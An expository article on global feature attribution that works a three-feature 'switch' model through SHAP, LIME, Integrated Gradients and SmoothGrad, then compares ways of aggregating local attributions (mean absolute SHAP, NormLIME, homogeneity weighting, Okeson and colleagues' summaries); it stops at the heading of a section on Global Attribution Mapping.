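# Global feature attribution: aggregating local explanations, and how the result compares with permutation importance and surrogate models

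## Local and global feature attributions

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides credit for a machine-learning model's behaviour among its inputs. Each input is called a feature, and may be a column in a table of loan applicants, a word in an email or a pixel in an image. A trained model f turns one row of feature values, x = (x₁, …, x_d), into a prediction f(x), such as a price or the probability of a disease. The true answer for that row is the target, and a loss measures how far the prediction is from the target. For numerical predictions, the usual loss is the squared error, (target − prediction)².

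The weights of a small linear model show how its output depends on each feature. A neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees has no such short list of weights, so researchers compute feature attributions after training. A local attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. A global attribution describes the model over a whole population, with one number per feature or one list of numbers per group of samples. Researchers get global attributions by averaging or clustering local ones, by measuring how much worse the model predicts after they shuffle a feature's values, or by training a simpler model to imitate the original and interpreting the simpler model.

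Statisticians have long used GAM to mean generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, used the same abbreviation for Global Attribution Mapping, a method that clusters local attributions. Below, GAM refers only to Global Attribution Mapping.

### Three questions about importance

"Which features matter most to this model?" can mean at least three things: which features moved this particular prediction, which move the model's outputs in general, and which make the model accurate. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how these differ.

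Call it the switch example. It has three independent features. A and B each equal +1 or −1 with equal chance. G equals 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The model is

f = (1 − G)A + GB,

so the output is A three times in four and B the rest of the time, with G choosing between them. The target equals f, which means the model makes no errors at all. Lower-case a and b stand for the values of A and B in a given row.

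For the row A = −1, B = +1, G = 1, the output is +1. Explaining this prediction requires a baseline to compare it with. The average output is 0, so the explanation has to account for a move from 0 to +1. This move could be credited to G as well as to B, the more obvious source, because the output would have been −1 if G had been 0.

For outputs in general, *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses the variance, across the population, of the output one would expect from knowing only some of the features. In the switch example, the total variance is 1. Someone who knows only A expects an output of 0.75A, which has variance 0.5625. Knowing only B gives 0.0625. Knowing only G gives 0, because the expected output is 0 whichever way the switch points. A and B together give 0.625, and adding G brings the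 remaining 0.375. G's contribution is therefore 0 if it is counted first and 0.375 if it is counted last. Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar pattern in a boosted-tree model of California house prices, where median income had almost no effect on its own but a strong one through its interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude.

Replacing the variance with the loss shows which features make the model accurate. In the original switch example, this makes no substantive difference because the model is perfect, so the variance that a set of features explains equals the squared error it removes. Suppose instead that f stays the same but the target is a fair coin toss, +1 or −1, unrelated to A, B and G. Every local attribution defined below stays exactly the same, because none of them uses the target. But the model's expected squared error is now 2, while a constant guess of 0 would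 score 1. Shuffling A among the rows leaves the error at 2, so A contributes nothing to accuracy even though it still affects the outputs.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes the same distinction between the sensitivity of outputs and the predictiveness of features. It classifies the local methods LIME and SHAP as measures of sensitivity, and permutation importance, the rise in loss after shuffling one feature's values, as a measure of predictiveness. Some applied researchers now report one measure of each kind. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of economic games, reports permutation importance for predictive performance and SHAP for the size and direction of a feature's effect on predictions.

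### Removing a feature

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods, both local and global, work by removing features and recording what changes. Three choices define a method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to track (a prediction or a loss), and how to condense the results into one score per feature. Most of the confusion about importance comes from the choice of behaviour, while most of the technical disagreement is about how to remove features.

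Removal is harder than it sounds. A model trained on three inputs will not run on two, so something has to stand in for the missing value. Write S for the set of features one keeps, x_S for their values in the row under study, and v(S) for the output after removing the rest. The common stand-ins are these:

- A baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where b is a fixed reference input such as all zeros.
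- Marginal removal, also called interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the removed features take values drawn from the data without regard to x_S.
- Conditional removal, also called observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the draws have to be plausible given x_S.

Marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are independent, but can disagree badly when they are not. Suppose a model outputs A and nothing else, and the data contain another column C that always equals A. Under marginal removal, C gets no credit because changing it never changes the output. Under conditional removal, C determines A, so v({C}) = a, and a split that treats A and C equally gives each half the credit. The marginal answer is cleaner, but computing it requires running the model on rows such as A = +1, C = −1, which never occur.

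For a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with normally distributed features, Fumagalli and colleagues write out the difference between marginal and conditional removal. When only x₁ is kept, marginal removal gives it the effect β₁(x₁ − μ₁), where μ₁ is its mean. Conditional removal adds β₂(x₁ − μ₁) × cov(x₁, x₂)/var(x₁), which is the part of x₂'s effect that x₁ predicts. So x₁ can have a large effect under conditional removal even when β₁ = 0. In a simulation with four features, one of them pure noise, they raised every correlation to 0.9 and found that each feature, including the noise feature, had an equally high effect when taken alone under conditional removal.

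Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey (2026) summarize the positions in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional version mistakes association for causation, and recommended the marginal one for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured the conditional version for risk management, arguing that marginal removal evaluates a model at points that never occur in the data. Covert and colleagues also favour conditional removal, as the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Much of this disagreement seems to be about purpose. An engineer checking what a function computes wants C to get zero, while an analyst who wants to know which columns carry information about the output has no reason to favour A over its exact copy.

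None of this affects the switch example, whose features are independent.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. The features are the players and v(S) is the payoff. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

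where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the set. The factorials look worse than they are. Put the features in a random order, reveal them one at a time, and note how far the expected output moves when feature i arrives. The SHAP value is the average of that move over all orders.

This makes the switch example quick. What A contributes on arrival depends only on whether G has arrived yet. In half of all orders A comes before G, and then the expected output moves by 0.75a, since the output has a three-in-four chance of being A. In the other half the switch is already known, and A moves the output by a if G = 0 and by nothing if G = 1. Averaging the halves,

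- when G = 0, A gets ½(0.75a) + ½(a) = 0.875a;
- when G = 1, A gets ½(0.75a) + ½(0) = 0.375a.

The same argument for B, which has a one-in-four chance of being the output, gives 0.125b when G = 0 and 0.625b when G = 1. The three values must add up to the output minus the average output. The average is 0, so G's value is the output minus the values for A and B, which is 0.125(a − b) when G = 0 and 0.375(b − a) when G = 1. In the row A = −1, B = +1, G = 1, the values for A, B and G are −0.375, 0.625 and 0.75, which sum to the output of +1.

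Lundberg and Lee call that summing-up property local accuracy. They combine it with missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its attribution must not fall), and show that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature terms, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three. The theorem takes v as given, so whoever computes SHAP values still has to choose how to remove features. Two people can therefore report "SHAP values" for the same row of the same model and mean different quantities. The original paper is a source of this confusion because it defines SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximates them by assuming independent features, which amounts to marginal removal.

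The exact formula is also slow to compute. It needs v for all 2^d subsets, about a million for 20 features, and each v is an expectation that requires its own sampling. Software therefore samples subsets or exploits the structure of the model. For tree ensembles, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in polynomial time.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a year older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The procedure makes many altered copies z of the input, each with some features kept and others replaced. It runs f on every copy, weights the copies by closeness to the original, and fits a linear model g to the results. Formally it minimises

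Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²),

where z′ is a string of ones and zeros that marks which features the copy keeps, D is the copy's distance from the original, σ is the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g short, for instance by capping the number of words in the explanation. The coefficients of g are the attribution. For tables, as Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, describe it, the replacement values come from a suitable distribution or from a fixed reference.

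Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed the prediction for one post to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This local attribution exposed the problem, but showing its extent took a count over the whole dataset, which found "Posting" in 22 percent of the training examples, 99 percent of them in the atheism class.

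LIME's weakness is that its attributions depend on the neighbourhood width σ, and no theory determines the right value. The switch example shows this with an idealised version of LIME that samples every combination of kept and replaced features equally often, uses marginal draws as replacements, sets D² to the number of replaced features, and has unlimited samples and no penalty. In a row with G = 1, the coefficient of A is 0.75a times the weighted share of copies in which the sampler replaced G. For a very wide neighbourhood that share is one half, so the coefficient is 0.375a, the same as A's SHAP value. With the same model and row, the coefficient falls to 0.20a for σ = 1 and about 0.01a for σ = 0.5.

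The fitted line can also miss the point it is meant to explain. With σ = 1, in the row A = −1, B = +1, G = 1, the LIME model outputs 0.89 where f outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights fixes this. The regression returns exact Shapley values if it has no penalty and weights each combination of s kept features out of d by (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. They named this version Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are kept, which forces the line through both of those points.

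In practice, LIME also adds sampling noise, so repeated runs on the same input can give noticeably different explanations. Knab and colleagues list this instability among LIME's main known problems.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Another approach starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. Computing it for a neural network takes little computation, but it can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient alone would give x no credit, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

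Their remedy is to add up gradients along the way. Choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Walk in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and accumulate the gradient at every step:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, corresponds to local accuracy in SHAP.

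For the switch example, take the all-zero baseline, where f = 0. The gradients are 1 − G for A, G for B, and B − A for G. When G = 0, the path never leaves G = 0, so A gets a, and B and G get nothing: (a, 0, 0). When G = 1, the switch slides from 0 to 1 along with everything else, and its position at step α is just α. Then

- A gets a × ∫(1 − α) dα = 0.5a;
- B gets b × ∫α dα = 0.5b;
- G gets 1 × ∫α(b − a) dα = 0.5(b − a).

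These values differ from SHAP's only because of the baseline. When the baseline moves from zero to the feature averages, (0, 0, 0.25), Integrated Gradients reproduces the SHAP values exactly: 0.875a, 0.125b and 0.125(a − b) when G = 0, and 0.375a, 0.625b and 0.375(b − a) when G = 1. Fumagalli and colleagues prove the underlying general result that marginal removal is equivalent to replacing features with their averages if the features are independent and f is linear in each feature separately. Integrated Gradients and Shapley averaging both split a product of deviations from the baseline evenly, so they give the same values when the baseline is the feature averages.

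In the rows where G = 0, G gets no credit whatever the values of A and B, because it already sits at its baseline value and the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero. Yet if a and b differ, flipping G would reverse the output. Likewise, with a black baseline, a black pixel in an image gets no credit, even if the model's task is to detect a black ball. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this dependence on the baseline with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½, while from (1, 0) the attribution is (0, 1). Both attributions are correct, since each accounts for a different change.

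For functions that are not well-behaved, the two methods can give different attributions even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value at every step of the path. Shapley averaging gives each feature ½, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

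They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable features alike, but this claim has not held up as first stated. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point to published counterexamples and give four sets of axioms that each uniquely identify the method within a class of attribution methods. Practitioners can take some reassurance from these results, but all of them assume that a baseline has already been chosen.

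Integrated Gradients also depends on the model's outputs at inputs that no real row contains, which matters for tables with yes-or-no columns. Replacing G with G² in the formula gives f = (1 − G²)A + G²B. Since G is always 0 or 1, the outputs for all eight possible rows stay the same, and so do the SHAP values. But when G = 1, Integrated Gradients from the zero baseline now attributes ⅔a to A instead of ½a, because the path passes through fractional values of G, where the two formulas differ. Training a neural network on such data does not determine how it behaves at G = 0.5.

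### SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT

Gradients of image classifiers tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person, and proposed averaging the fluctuations away:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here ∇f is the list of gradients for all features, and each εₖ is a new random noise sample. In the SmoothGrad experiments, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of one input, not over the samples of a dataset, so the result is still a local attribution for that image alone.

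The evidence for the method is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged the method's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth to score the maps against. A map that looks better to a person is not necessarily closer to what the network computes.

In the switch example the noise cancels, and SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient: (1, 0, b − a) when G = 0 and (0, 1, b − a) when G = 1. A therefore gets zero attribution when the output is b. These attributions are rates of change and do not add up to the output. Many implementations also take absolute values before averaging. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whereas the absolute average is not the gradient of any blurred model. With absolute values,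 A gets an attribution of about 0.8σ when G = 1, all of it from the added noise.

DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares a network's activations with those at a reference input and passes the differences back to the features in a single backward pass.

### Credit for a feature that the output does not depend on

Side by side, the local values for the switch example are:

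| Method | A when G = 0 | B when G = 0 | G when G = 0 | A when G = 1 | B when G = 1 | G when G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.875a | 0.125b | 0.125(a − b) | 0.375a | 0.625b | 0.375(b − a) |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.93a | 0.07b | 0.18(a − b) | 0.20a | 0.80b | 0.55(b − a) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | a | 0 | 0 | 0.5a | 0.5b | 0.5(b − a) |
| SmoothGrad, signed | 1 | 0 | b − a | 0 | 1 | b − a |

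In the rows where G = 1, the output is b, so changing only A would not change the prediction. SHAP still attributes 0.375a to A, and Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5a to it, which equals B's attribution up to sign.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, regard this as a basic failure. They argue that a local attribution should give nothing to a feature that neither influences the output at that point nor carries information about a feature that does. Their main example resembles the switch: one linear formula applies when a feature X₆ is negative, and another, with different features, applies when it is positive. They prove that SHAP credits the features of the unused formula in proportion to the probability that it would have applied. The switch example fits this pattern, since 0.375 is half of the 0.75 probability that G = 0. The features are independent and the calculation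 is exact, so neither correlated data nor too few samples can explain the result. Amoukou and Brunel report the same weakness in LIME.

Their theorem is more convincing than their measurements. On a version of the model with two features in each formula and an even chance of either applying, they report that SHAP's top two included only 41 percent of the truly active features, against 53 percent for LIME. The SHAP figure seems too low for exact values. By the ordering argument above, an active feature in that model has a coefficient of 0.75 and an inactive one 0.25, so although some attribution does leak to inactive features, it should usually be too little to reverse the ranking.

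SHAP values account for the difference between this output and the average output, and they include cases in which the value of the switch, G, is not yet known. A is informative in those cases, so it receives credit. G's value, 0.375(b − a), contains a −0.375a term that exactly cancels A's share. The credit is therefore consistent as accounting, but it is wrong as a list of the inputs this prediction depends on, which is probably how most people read a SHAP chart. The Integrated Gradients value has a similar explanation, because the path to G = 1 starts at G = 0, where A determines the output.

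Ribeiro and colleagues warned early on that globally important features may not be important locally, and vice versa. SHAP's local values blur this distinction, because part of A's value in a G = 1 row reflects what the model does in other rows. Averaging the absolute values over a dataset counts that 0.375 in the quarter of rows where A made no difference.

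## Averaging local attributions into one ranking

The usual way to turn local attributions into a global one is to drop their signs and average them over a sample of rows. If φⱼ(k) is the attribution of feature j in row k, the feature's score over n rows is

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ(k)|.

When the φ's are SHAP values, this score is mean absolute SHAP. The SHAP software package's documentation for its *bar plot* defines a feature's global importance this way. According to *φ-Table* (2025), a ranking by size of attribution is still the common format for global SHAP results.

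In the switch example, A's SHAP value has size 0.875 in the three quarters of rows where G = 0 and 0.375 in the rest, so A's score is 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.75. The same calculation gives B a score of 0.25. The size of G's SHAP value is 0.125 times the gap between A and B where G = 0, and 0.375 times the gap in the rest. The gap is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, and G's score is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.1875.

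The scores of A and B equal the shares of rows in which the model outputs each of them, but only because two errors cancel. SHAP gives A slightly too little credit in the rows where A is the output, and some credit in the rows where it is not. An eighth of A's score, and three eighths of B's, comes from rows in which changing that feature would not have changed the output.

Other local methods can give different rankings. Mean absolute Integrated Gradients, from the all-zero baseline, gives 0.875 for A and 0.125 each for B and G. Idealised LIME with σ = 1 gives 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.27 for G, which puts G ahead of B. G's LIME score ranges from 0.1875 for a very wide neighbourhood to 0.375 for a very narrow one, while the scores for A and B don't change. Averaging over a whole population doesn't remove the need to choose a baseline or neighbourhood.

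Mean absolute SHAP values also depend on the scale of the classifier's output, which can be a probability p, its log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), or a yes-or-no decision. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares these scales for a model with two features, using the sum of absolute Shapley values, which ranks features exactly as the mean does. On the log-odds scale, the ratio of the two features' scores is β₁σ₁/(β₂σ₂), where β is a feature's weight and σ its standard deviation. On the probability scale, the ratio matches the log-odds ratio when the variance is low and the yes-or-no ratio when the variance is high. Two bar charts of mean absolute SHAP values for the same classifier can therefore differ because they use different output scales.

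In each row, SHAP values add up to the output minus its average, but their absolute values may not, so the bars can't be read as percentages of the output. In the switch example, the three scores add up to 1.1875, while the average size of the output is 1.

### Why the signs have to go

If the analyst keeps the signs, A's attributions in the switch example average to 0, because they are positive when A = +1 and equally negative when A = −1. The averages for B and G are also 0, so the model would appear to use none of its three inputs.

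For SHAP, this cancellation does not depend on the example being symmetrical. Local accuracy, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) lists as efficiency, makes the sum of all features' SHAP values average zero across the population used to compute the average prediction. With conditional removal, or with marginal removal and independent features, each feature's signed mean is also zero, because the expected output given any set of features has the same average, and revealing one more feature does not change that average. Any nonzero signed mean in these cases is sampling noise or a sign that the explained rows differ from the background rows.

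Signed means are informative when the comparison point is not the average prediction for the data being averaged. With Integrated Gradients and a fixed baseline, the features' signed means add up to the average output minus the baseline's output. A feature's signed mean SHAP value within a subgroup, such as applicants under 25, describes how the feature moves that group's predictions relative to everyone's.

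Squaring also stops the cancellation. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends using the variance of a feature's SHAP values to check whether the feature matters globally, because a value of zero at one point is weak evidence that the feature is unimportant. In its example, cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), each feature's attribution crosses zero at some inputs although the model depends on both features throughout. For the switch example, the variances are 0.61, 0.11 and 0.09. The ranking matches the one from mean absolute SHAP, but G is closer to B because squaring gives extra weight to the few rows where G's attribution is large.

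Neither version shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. To see that, one has to pair each attribution with the feature's value. A's SHAP value always has the same sign as A, so a higher A raises the output. No summary can give G a single direction, because flipping G raises the output when B exceeds A and lowers it when A exceeds B.

### Ranking words from LIME weights

In a table, every row has a value for every column, so summing and averaging local attributions give the same ranking. In text, most words are missing from most documents, so whoever aggregates the attributions has to decide how much a word's frequency should count toward its rank.

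Ribeiro and colleagues, in the original LIME paper, scored a word by

Iⱼ = √( Σ |Wⱼ(k)| ),

where Wⱼ(k) is the LIME weight of word j in document k. They needed the score for SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a few predictions to show a person. The square root matters there, because the procedure adds up the scores of different words. As a ranking, though, the formula is identical to the plain sum, and "the" can beat a telling word by collecting a tiny weight in thousands of documents.

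Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) made this objection in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* and proposed two replacements. One, average importance, divides the sum of a word's absolute weights by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero weight. This assumes that a word matters about equally wherever it occurs. If a word is decisive in hockey posts but irrelevant in posts about religion, the assumption fails and the word's average falls.

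Their homogeneity-weighted importance is meant for such words. It computes Ribeiro's score separately over the documents that the model assigns to each class c, converts the results into shares p_c that add up to 1, and measures how evenly the word spreads across classes with the Shannon entropy H = −Σ p_c log p_c. The final score is

(1 − (H − H_min)/(H_max − H_min)) × Iⱼ,

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. A word whose weight falls entirely in hockey posts has zero entropy and keeps its full score. The most evenly spread word drops to zero.

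To compare the three, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document in order of their global rank and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They tested a recurrent network that classified 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp as positive or negative with 85 percent accuracy, and a convolutional network that sorted the 20 Newsgroups posts into 20 groups with about 75 percent accuracy. They removed up to 20 words per sentence and up to 50 per post.

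Deleting words in the order given by Ribeiro's score worked barely better than deleting them at random, and no better over the first few deletions, where a good ranking should do best. Both replacements clearly beat it. Average importance did slightly better than homogeneity weighting on the two-class sentiment task, while homogeneity weighting led by more on the newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, but with twenty, an average mixes the class that a word identifies with many that it does not.

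The evidence against the sum is stronger than the evidence for the average, because the test favors rare words. If a word occurs in only one document, its average importance is its LIME weight in that document. Van der Linden and colleagues computed the rankings and ran the deletions on the same test set, so for these words the global ranking is effectively the local one.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found the same problem with Anchor, a local method that marks a word as an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when the rest of the document is randomly rewritten. Sums favour frequent words that pick up noise, while averages give the top score to a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor. Homogeneity weighting helped little, because most anchors already appeared in only one class. Their score takes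 a word's share of all anchor occurrences and subtracts a multiple of its share of non-anchor occurrences. This keeps words like "the", which have a large share of both, from ranking high. They also changed the deletion test to remove one fixed list of top words from the whole collection. Documents without those words stay unchanged, so a list of one-off words would score badly.

### NormLIME

Van der Linden and colleagues kept one assumption from Ribeiro's score, that a weight of 0.2 means the same in every explanation. They doubted it, though, because the size of LIME's weights depends on how many features the explanation contains and on the prediction it must reproduce.

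Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, changed exactly this. Their score, NormLIME, multiplies each absolute weight by its share of the explanation it comes from, then averages over the nⱼ explanations that use the feature:

Sⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ |wⱼ(k)| × |wⱼ(k)| / Σᵢ |wᵢ(k)|.

A weight of 0.2 counts as 0.1 in an explanation whose absolute weights total 0.4, but as 0.02 in one where they total 2. Averaging only over inputs that the model assigns to one class gives a separate score for that class.

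Ahern and colleagues tested four methods on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network with 99.04 percent accuracy. For each digit, they made a class-level map of the important pixels with each method and asked people on Mechanical Turk which map best highlighted the pixels that distinguish that digit from the other nine. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 83 completed surveys. NormLIME got 939 votes, LIME 438, VarGrad (the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of an image) 151, and SmoothGrad 132.

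The margin was large, but the voters never saw how the network behaved. They judged whether a map matched their own idea of what makes a 9 a 9, and the instructions had already shown them, with a worked example, what a good map of a 4 looks like. If the network had recognised digits by some strange cue, a perfectly accurate map would have lost the vote. Ahern and colleagues also define their LIME baseline differently from Ribeiro's score, as the square root of the sum of squared weights, which can change the ranking of features.

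Ahern and colleagues also ran a test without human judges. They removed the features that each method ranked lowest, retrained the network and measured the new error. Removing half the pixels did not reduce accuracy with either NormLIME or SHAP. Beyond 60 percent, SHAP and plain LIME did better than NormLIME. NormLIME was clearly better on the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer, where removing 80 percent of them added no error, compared with 0.3 percentage points for LIME, the next best. Because the network is retrained each time, these results show which features are useful for recognising digits, as Ahern and colleagues acknowledge, and are weaker evidence of which ones the original network relied on.

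### Four summaries of the same SHAP values

All of these scores reduce a feature's attributions to some kind of average. In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues studied what happens when developers also see other summaries.

The researchers began in the summer of 2020 by interviewing ten people who build machine-learning models, including data scientists and PhD students in medicine, retail and finance. Nine had used SHAP. The interviews covered interpretability tools in general, and the participants described more than forty strategies for using them. All ten used mean absolute rankings, whether to check if a model relied on sensible features, to choose which features to study closely, or to explain the model to colleagues. But one called ranking features a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some complained that the mean gives too little weight to features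 that are rare but influential when present.

Okeson and colleagues then compared four summaries of a feature's SHAP values over the training data:

- the mean absolute value;
- the range, from the lowest attribution to the highest;
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th;
- the frequency in the top three, meaning the share of rows in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions.

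One of their models predicts from 1994 US census records (the Adult dataset) whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people have extremely high losses. Capital gain ranks third by the mean but is among the top three features for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours are in the top three for 34 percent, although their mean is only 0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gain. So capital gain has a large effect on the predictions for a minority of people, while hours have a moderate effect for more people. Readers can't tell from the usual bar chart which of these patterns produced a given bar.

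The other model predicts the risk of death using data from NHANES, a long-running US health study. Red and white blood cell counts both have a large range there, but only the white cell count also ranks highly by typical range. A few outliers probably explain the red cell count's large range.

Even the switch example gives conflicting results. It has only three features, so all of them are always in the top three. The last row therefore counts how often each feature has the largest attribution. No features tie for first place, so no counts need to be split.

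| Summary of SHAP values | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Range | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Typical range | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Largest in the row | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

B ranks above G by mean, ranks below it by range, and ties with it by frequency. All three rankings are correct. G's attribution is zero in half of all rows, but when G = 1 and the two signals disagree, it is larger than B's attribution in any row.

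Seven of the ten interviewees came back for the main study, an interview of about an hour. Each looked at a notebook with the usual SHAP bar chart, then at another with all four rankings. Four people saw the census model and three, who worked with medical data, saw the mortality model. For each notebook, they had to say what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it.

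Three participants looked for features that ranked highly on every list and felt more confident about them. One became confident that age was the clearest thing the census model had learned. Five looked for disagreements between the lists. One of them noticed that capital gain's rank changed from list to list and traced this to outliers in the data. Another investigated diastolic blood pressure because it was often in the top three, and found patients with readings below 20. Such readings are hardly possible in a living person and probably indicate missing or mistyped values.

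After the first notebook, most participants described the model by a few top features. After the second, they began to doubt those answers. One said the new charts had "broadened my confidence intervals" on the importance of each feature, and another no longer knew which chart to trust. Participants also worried about time, and one who thought more vigilance was needed said that people in industry would probably skip the extra charts when rushed.

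Okeson and colleagues had hoped to make users less confident in the simple ranking, and they count the added doubt as a success. They may well be right, but the study did not measure whether anyone understood the model better afterwards. All participants saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the change could have come from looking at the same model a second time. The notebooks also listed possible uses for each summary, and participants largely followed those suggestions. The study shows that extra summaries can lead people to outliers and suspicious values in the data, but with seven participants, all experienced users, it cannot establish how often this happens.

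The first notebook already contained SHAP's beeswarm plots, which draw every row's attribution as a dot. These plots showed outliers and minorities, but participants still described the model by its top few bars.

### When one average is enough

Computing time used to be part of the case for the single average, but most of that time goes into the local attributions. Mor and colleagues report that the released Anchor code took almost two days on 10,000 documents, and more than an hour even after they optimised it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) estimates that SHAP values for one kidney-disease dataset would take almost two days of processor time with general-purpose sampling, which TreeSHAP avoids. Once the values exist, computing a range or a percentile takes almost no extra time. The single average does save the reader time, which seems a good enough reason to use it for a first check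 that a model relies on reasonable features, or on a slide that people will see only briefly.

Mean absolute attribution is a poor guide to rare effects. A feature that moves every prediction by 0.1 gets the same score as one that moves a single prediction in a hundred by 10. In a mortality model, *Explainable AI for Trees* found many medical measurements that had low average importance but sharply raised the predicted risk for some people. These rare, large effects almost always raised risk rather than lowering it, because there are many more ways to die unusually early than to live unusually long. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* notes that the default order favours broad average impact, and suggests sorting by the maximum absolute value to find features with large effects on individuals. That would be the better default in a hospital, provided someone first checks the extreme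 values for typing errors.

Averaging also loses the direction of each feature's effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured this loss in one case in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They took their features from GPT-2, a small language model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate signals. They computed SHAP values for simple classifiers that predict a film review's sentiment from these signals. Then they switched signals off in 100 sentences and measured the change in GPT-2's relative likelihood of predicting "wonderful" over "awful".

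Among the signals active in a given sentence, that sentence's SHAP values were no better than the average over sentences at ranking signals by the size of their effect. For the linear classifier, the mean rank correlations were 0.20 for the local values and 0.29 for the average. For a small neural classifier, the average was clearly better, at 0.37 against 0.08. The local values had seemed far better for the linear classifier when inactive signals were included (0.41 against −0.27), but many signals with a high average are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive signal does nothing. The local values still predicted the direction of the effect better among active signals, with correlations of 0.14 against −0.31 for the linear classifier and 0.09 against −0.44 for the neural one. These local correlations are also too weak to rely on, but Xie and Al-Moubayed's results suggest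 that an average can still rank signals usefully by size after its signs have become misleading.

Averaging also hides differences between subgroups. In the switch example, among the rows where G = 0, mean absolute SHAP is 0.875 for A and 0.125 each for B and G. Where G = 1, B leads with 0.625, and A and G tie at 0.375. The overall ranking, with A three times as important as B, is therefore wrong for the quarter of the population where G = 1. SHAP's software can draw separate bars for groups that the analyst names, such as men and women. It can also fit a decision tree to find groups with different attributions. When set to find two groups in the census data, the tree separated people with low capital gains from people with high ones.

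## How Global Attribution Mapping works

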